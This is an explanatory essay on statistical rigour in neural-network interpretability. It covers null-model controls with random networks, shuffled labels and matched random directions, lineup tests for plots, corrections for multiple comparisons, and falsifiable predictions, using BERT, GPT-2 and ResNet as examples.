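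The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With only 20 null models, one random network that matches BERT by chance is enough to make a layer fail, and BERT's advantage did grow in the later layers. The parts-of-speech result is also fragile. The p-values for the middle layers can't have been below 0.048, but correcting for tests on twelve layers would require 0.05/12, or 0.0042, which takes at least 239 null models. Random networks need no training, so using a few hundred should be practical for a probe, though not for a method that trains a large autoencoder on each.

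### Several explanations for the same data

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, so beating the random one shows that training contributed to the result, but not that the researcher has described the result correctly. For example, a feature that responds to exclamation marks might easily beat its random counterparts at predicting sentiment, and a researcher could mistake it for a sentiment feature.

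They trace many of the field's problems to a lack of identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if it fits the observations better than any other explanation a researcher would accept. Suppose a model has two paths, A and B, and either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit diagram with only A would reproduce the behaviour, as would one with only B, and both would beat random networks by a wide margin. The effect of patching A is well defined, but it doesn't follow that A is where the model does the task. Birardi and Paulo found a similar ambiguity when two very different diagrams of one prompt passed the same test.

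Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors, then report the whole range of explanations that fit about equally well. In the example, the researcher can resolve the ambiguity by also testing what happens when A and B are removed together. The network has a definite structure, and the ambiguity arose from asking too few questions about it. However, nobody can test every combination in a real circuit with hundreds of parts, and Méloux and colleagues describe their framework as tentative.

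### Hiding the real plot among nineteen others

Ranking a network among random ones requires a number, but many claims begin with a pattern that somebody noticed in a plot without having defined it beforehand. For such cases, *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) presents the lineup test, which is modelled on a police identity parade. The researcher generates 19 datasets in which the structure is absent, plots them exactly like the real data, and puts the real plot in a random position among them. A viewer who has never seen the real plot then picks the plot that looks most different. If the real data have no more structure than the others, the viewer picks the real plot with probability 1/20, so a correct choice has a p-value of 0.05.

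The viewer may respond to a cluster, a gap, a curve or any other pattern. Nobody has to list the possible patterns in advance, because the viewer has just as many chances to find one in the null plots.

People need this help because they underestimate how uneven random data look. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) shows nine histograms of 500 people's accuracy on nine tasks. The data all come from a uniform distribution, in which every accuracy is equally likely, yet one histogram seems to peak around 70 per cent and another has hardly anyone scoring between 20 and 30 per cent. Both teams recommend that analysts practise on null plots before they look at real ones.

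The person who shows the plots shouldn't know which one is real either. An analyst can be a viewer only once, because afterwards they would recognise the real plot. Wickham and colleagues point out that failing to find the real plot isn't evidence that it has no structure.

With K viewers, of whom k pick the real plot, the p-value is the probability of at least k correct picks by chance:

p = Σ C(K, j) (1/20)ʲ (19/20)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to K

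(Both papers print the probability of at most k, which must be a slip.)

### A lineup for a training run

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that a principal-component plot of ResNet's training looks almost like that of a random walk. Both form a parabola, but the tips of ResNet's bend slightly outward. To test whether this difference is visible, a researcher could simulate 19 random walks with the same number of steps and the same step lengths as the training run, and plot the first two components of each. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so some plots may need to be flipped to make all 20 parabolas, including ResNet's, open the same way.

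Suppose the bent tips are just noticeable enough that each viewer has a 40 per cent chance of picking the real curve.

| Viewers | Correct picks needed | p-value with that many picks | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.044 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.012 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.036 | 0.97 |

Seven viewers would usually be enough, and ten would usually give a lower p-value.

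These numbers are right only if the viewers choose independently, but they all look at the same 20 panels. If the viewers agree completely on which panel is most striking, ten of them give no more evidence than one. The real plot would be that panel by chance in one lineup out of 20, and all ten would pick it. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models Using Statistics on Street Corners* (2015) adjusts its p-values for this dependence, and Graphics Group @ ISU's *Inference for Lineups* (2020) allows some null plots to be more interesting than others. The adjustment can be large. In an example from the lecture slides *Advanced plots and inference*, the p-value is 0.03, 0.26 or 0.47, depending on the assumed spread of viewers' interest over the null plots.

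A simple precaution is to give every viewer 19 new null plots. If ten viewers with identical taste all pick the real plot, they have chosen it over 190 null plots, so the p-value is 1/191, or about 0.005.

Even a unanimous result can be worthless if the null model is poor. Suppose the researcher makes the 19 fakes by shuffling the order of the saved networks. Lines joining the points in order would form a tangle in every fake and a smooth curve in the real plot. Every viewer would spot the real plot, and three viewers would be enough for a p-value of 0.000125. But this refutes only the idea that the order of the training steps makes no difference, which nobody believed, and a random walk would pass the same test.

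A null model can also fail by producing fakes that distract viewers. Buja and colleagues plotted smoothed wage curves for three groups of workers, and shuffled the group labels to make the fakes. The real difference is in the middle of the curves, but the smoothing method produces larger gaps at the ends, where data are scarce. Some fakes have more striking gaps than the real plot, so Buja and colleagues told viewers to concentrate on the areas with more data. Asking viewers why they chose a plot also helps, because they may have identified the real one by a trivial difference, such as its scale.

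### What four null models can rule out

The noise range for singular values and the nonsense word lists for simplices are also null models, each suited to one kind of claim. Suppose a researcher has found a direction in one layer of BERT that separates positive from negative film reviews with an accuracy of 0.78. The table compares the four most common types of null model on this example, using invented results for 99 repeats of each.

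| Null model | What it keeps | Accuracy | What 0.78 rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | trained network, reviews | 0.44–0.57 | a lucky fit to arbitrary labels |
| Random initialisation | architecture, reviews, labels | 0.61–0.70 | information that needs no training |
| Shuffled weights | the same, plus the values of the weights | 0.60–0.71 | an effect of the weights' sizes alone |
| Matched random directions | trained network, reviews, labels | 0.50–0.81 | nothing, since some do better |

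Shuffling the labels is the easiest control to run, and it is essential when the analysis used the labels to draw the picture. Buja and colleagues show this with data on 72 leukaemia patients and 3,571 genes. They looked for the two-dimensional projection that best separates three types of the disease. The real labels gave the clearest separation, but most plots with shuffled labels also had separate clusters, because with so many genes some projection will separate almost any grouping. Shuffling the labels doesn't test whether training matters, though, and the randomised BERT would pass.

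Comparing a trained network with a randomly initialised one tests whether a picture depends on training, but the two networks also differ in the sizes of their weights, which usually grow or shrink during learning. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix, the control suggested for spectrum charts, keeps their sizes the same. Neither control can show that the chosen direction is special, because a difference from the control could come from anything else the network learned.

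Only the comparison with matched random directions tests whether this direction is special. The researcher draws the random directions from the same layer and matches their variance, which excludes directions along which the activations barely vary. In the example, the direction does not beat the random ones. Since the trained network did beat the other three null models, BERT probably learned something about sentiment that is spread across the layer. The direction does contain that information, but it would be wrong to call it "the sentiment direction".

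For some methods, a control that uses no network is useful. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes tests of saliency maps that Adebayo and colleagues ran in 2018. Many of the methods produced almost the same map after the team re-initialised the network's weights or trained it on shuffled labels. Many maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses neither the network nor its training data.

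### Plots that nobody published

A lineup accounts for all the patterns a viewer might notice in one plot, but not for the other plots the researcher looked at first. If a researcher inspects a plot for each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, and each plot independently has a 5 per cent chance of looking striking by accident, about seven will, and the chance of at least one is 99.9 per cent. A paper that prints only the most striking plot, with a correct p-value of 0.05 for that plot, gives readers almost no evidence that the pattern is real.

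The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of plots. Here that gives 0.05/144, or 0.00035, and meeting it would take three unanimous viewers or 2,879 null models. Repeating the search on null networks is often better. For each null network, the researcher applies the same selection rule to all 144 heads and keeps the most striking plot. The researcher then compares the best real plot with the ones kept from the null networks, and 19 null networks are enough for a p-value of 0.05.

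If the scores of null heads are independent and follow a bell curve, a head that scores 2.8 standard deviations above the mean has a p-value of 0.003 by itself. But the best of 144 null heads would score at least that high in 31 per cent of cases.

Both corrections require a record of the search. Mazur and colleagues gave this record as a count for their image features, so readers can judge how selective their examples are. Researchers are less likely to count the layers, prompts and colour limits they tried. Leavitt and Morcos warn that inspecting pictures by eye adds many such choices and can work like an inkblot test, confirming what the researcher already believes.

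### Predictions that could fail

A p-value can show that a pattern is unlikely to be an accident, but it doesn't test the researcher's interpretation of it. Leavitt and Morcos ask researchers to make predictions that an experiment could refute, and to be most sceptical of the pictures that seem most intuitive.

Neurons that respond to one feature, such as curves, illustrate how to strengthen a hypothesis. The claim that these neurons are "the foundation" of the network's function is too vague to test. The prediction that such neurons exist can be tested, but some would probably exist by chance, and their existence doesn't show that the network needs them. It is better to predict that removing them lowers accuracy. The best version predicts a larger drop on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are for curves. It also includes an alternative hypothesis: if the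 network spreads curves over many neurons, removing a direction that combines several neurons should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

Even that version has weaknesses. Leavitt and Morcos say the two removals separate what is necessary from what is sufficient, but also note that removing single neurons can't test sufficiency. The researcher would also have to match the two removals in size, as with singular values, because a mixed direction may carry more activation.

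A suitable prediction for the sentiment direction would use a BERT fine-tuned to classify reviews. On new positive reviews, moving the activation along the direction to the average for negative reviews should lower the model's probability of "positive" by at least 20 percentage points. The probability should also fall more than it does for moves of the same length along at least 95 of 100 matched random directions. If either part of the prediction fails, the researcher should drop the label.

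### Room for exploration

One objection is that strict testing too early would make researchers abandon useful ideas. Buja and colleagues take this seriously, and use the term "missed discovery" for structure that analysts never find because they test only the hypotheses they already had. Wickham and colleagues warn that excessive scepticism prevents new discoveries, and Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step.

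A real pattern can also go unnoticed in a lineup when there is too little data. Buja and colleagues plot the daily returns of HSBC shares among seven versions with the days shuffled. With data from 2005 alone, the real series is almost impossible to find. With data from 1998 to 2005, it stands out because turbulent and calm periods alternate.

The solution is to explore freely and save the strict test for the patterns that survive. Suppose a team inspects 200 plots, of which 20 show something real, and its informal standard accepts 80 per cent of the real patterns and 5 per cent of the accidental ones. The team accepts 16 real patterns and 9 accidental ones, so 36 per cent of its findings are wrong. If it then tests those 25 on new prompts by the same standard, on average about 13 real patterns and 0.5 accidental ones remain, and the error rate falls below 4 per cent. This requires 25 more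 tests and rejects about three real patterns, which the team can still report as unconfirmed. New prompts are easy to find for a picture of activations, but retesting a picture of weights requires another training run with a different seed.
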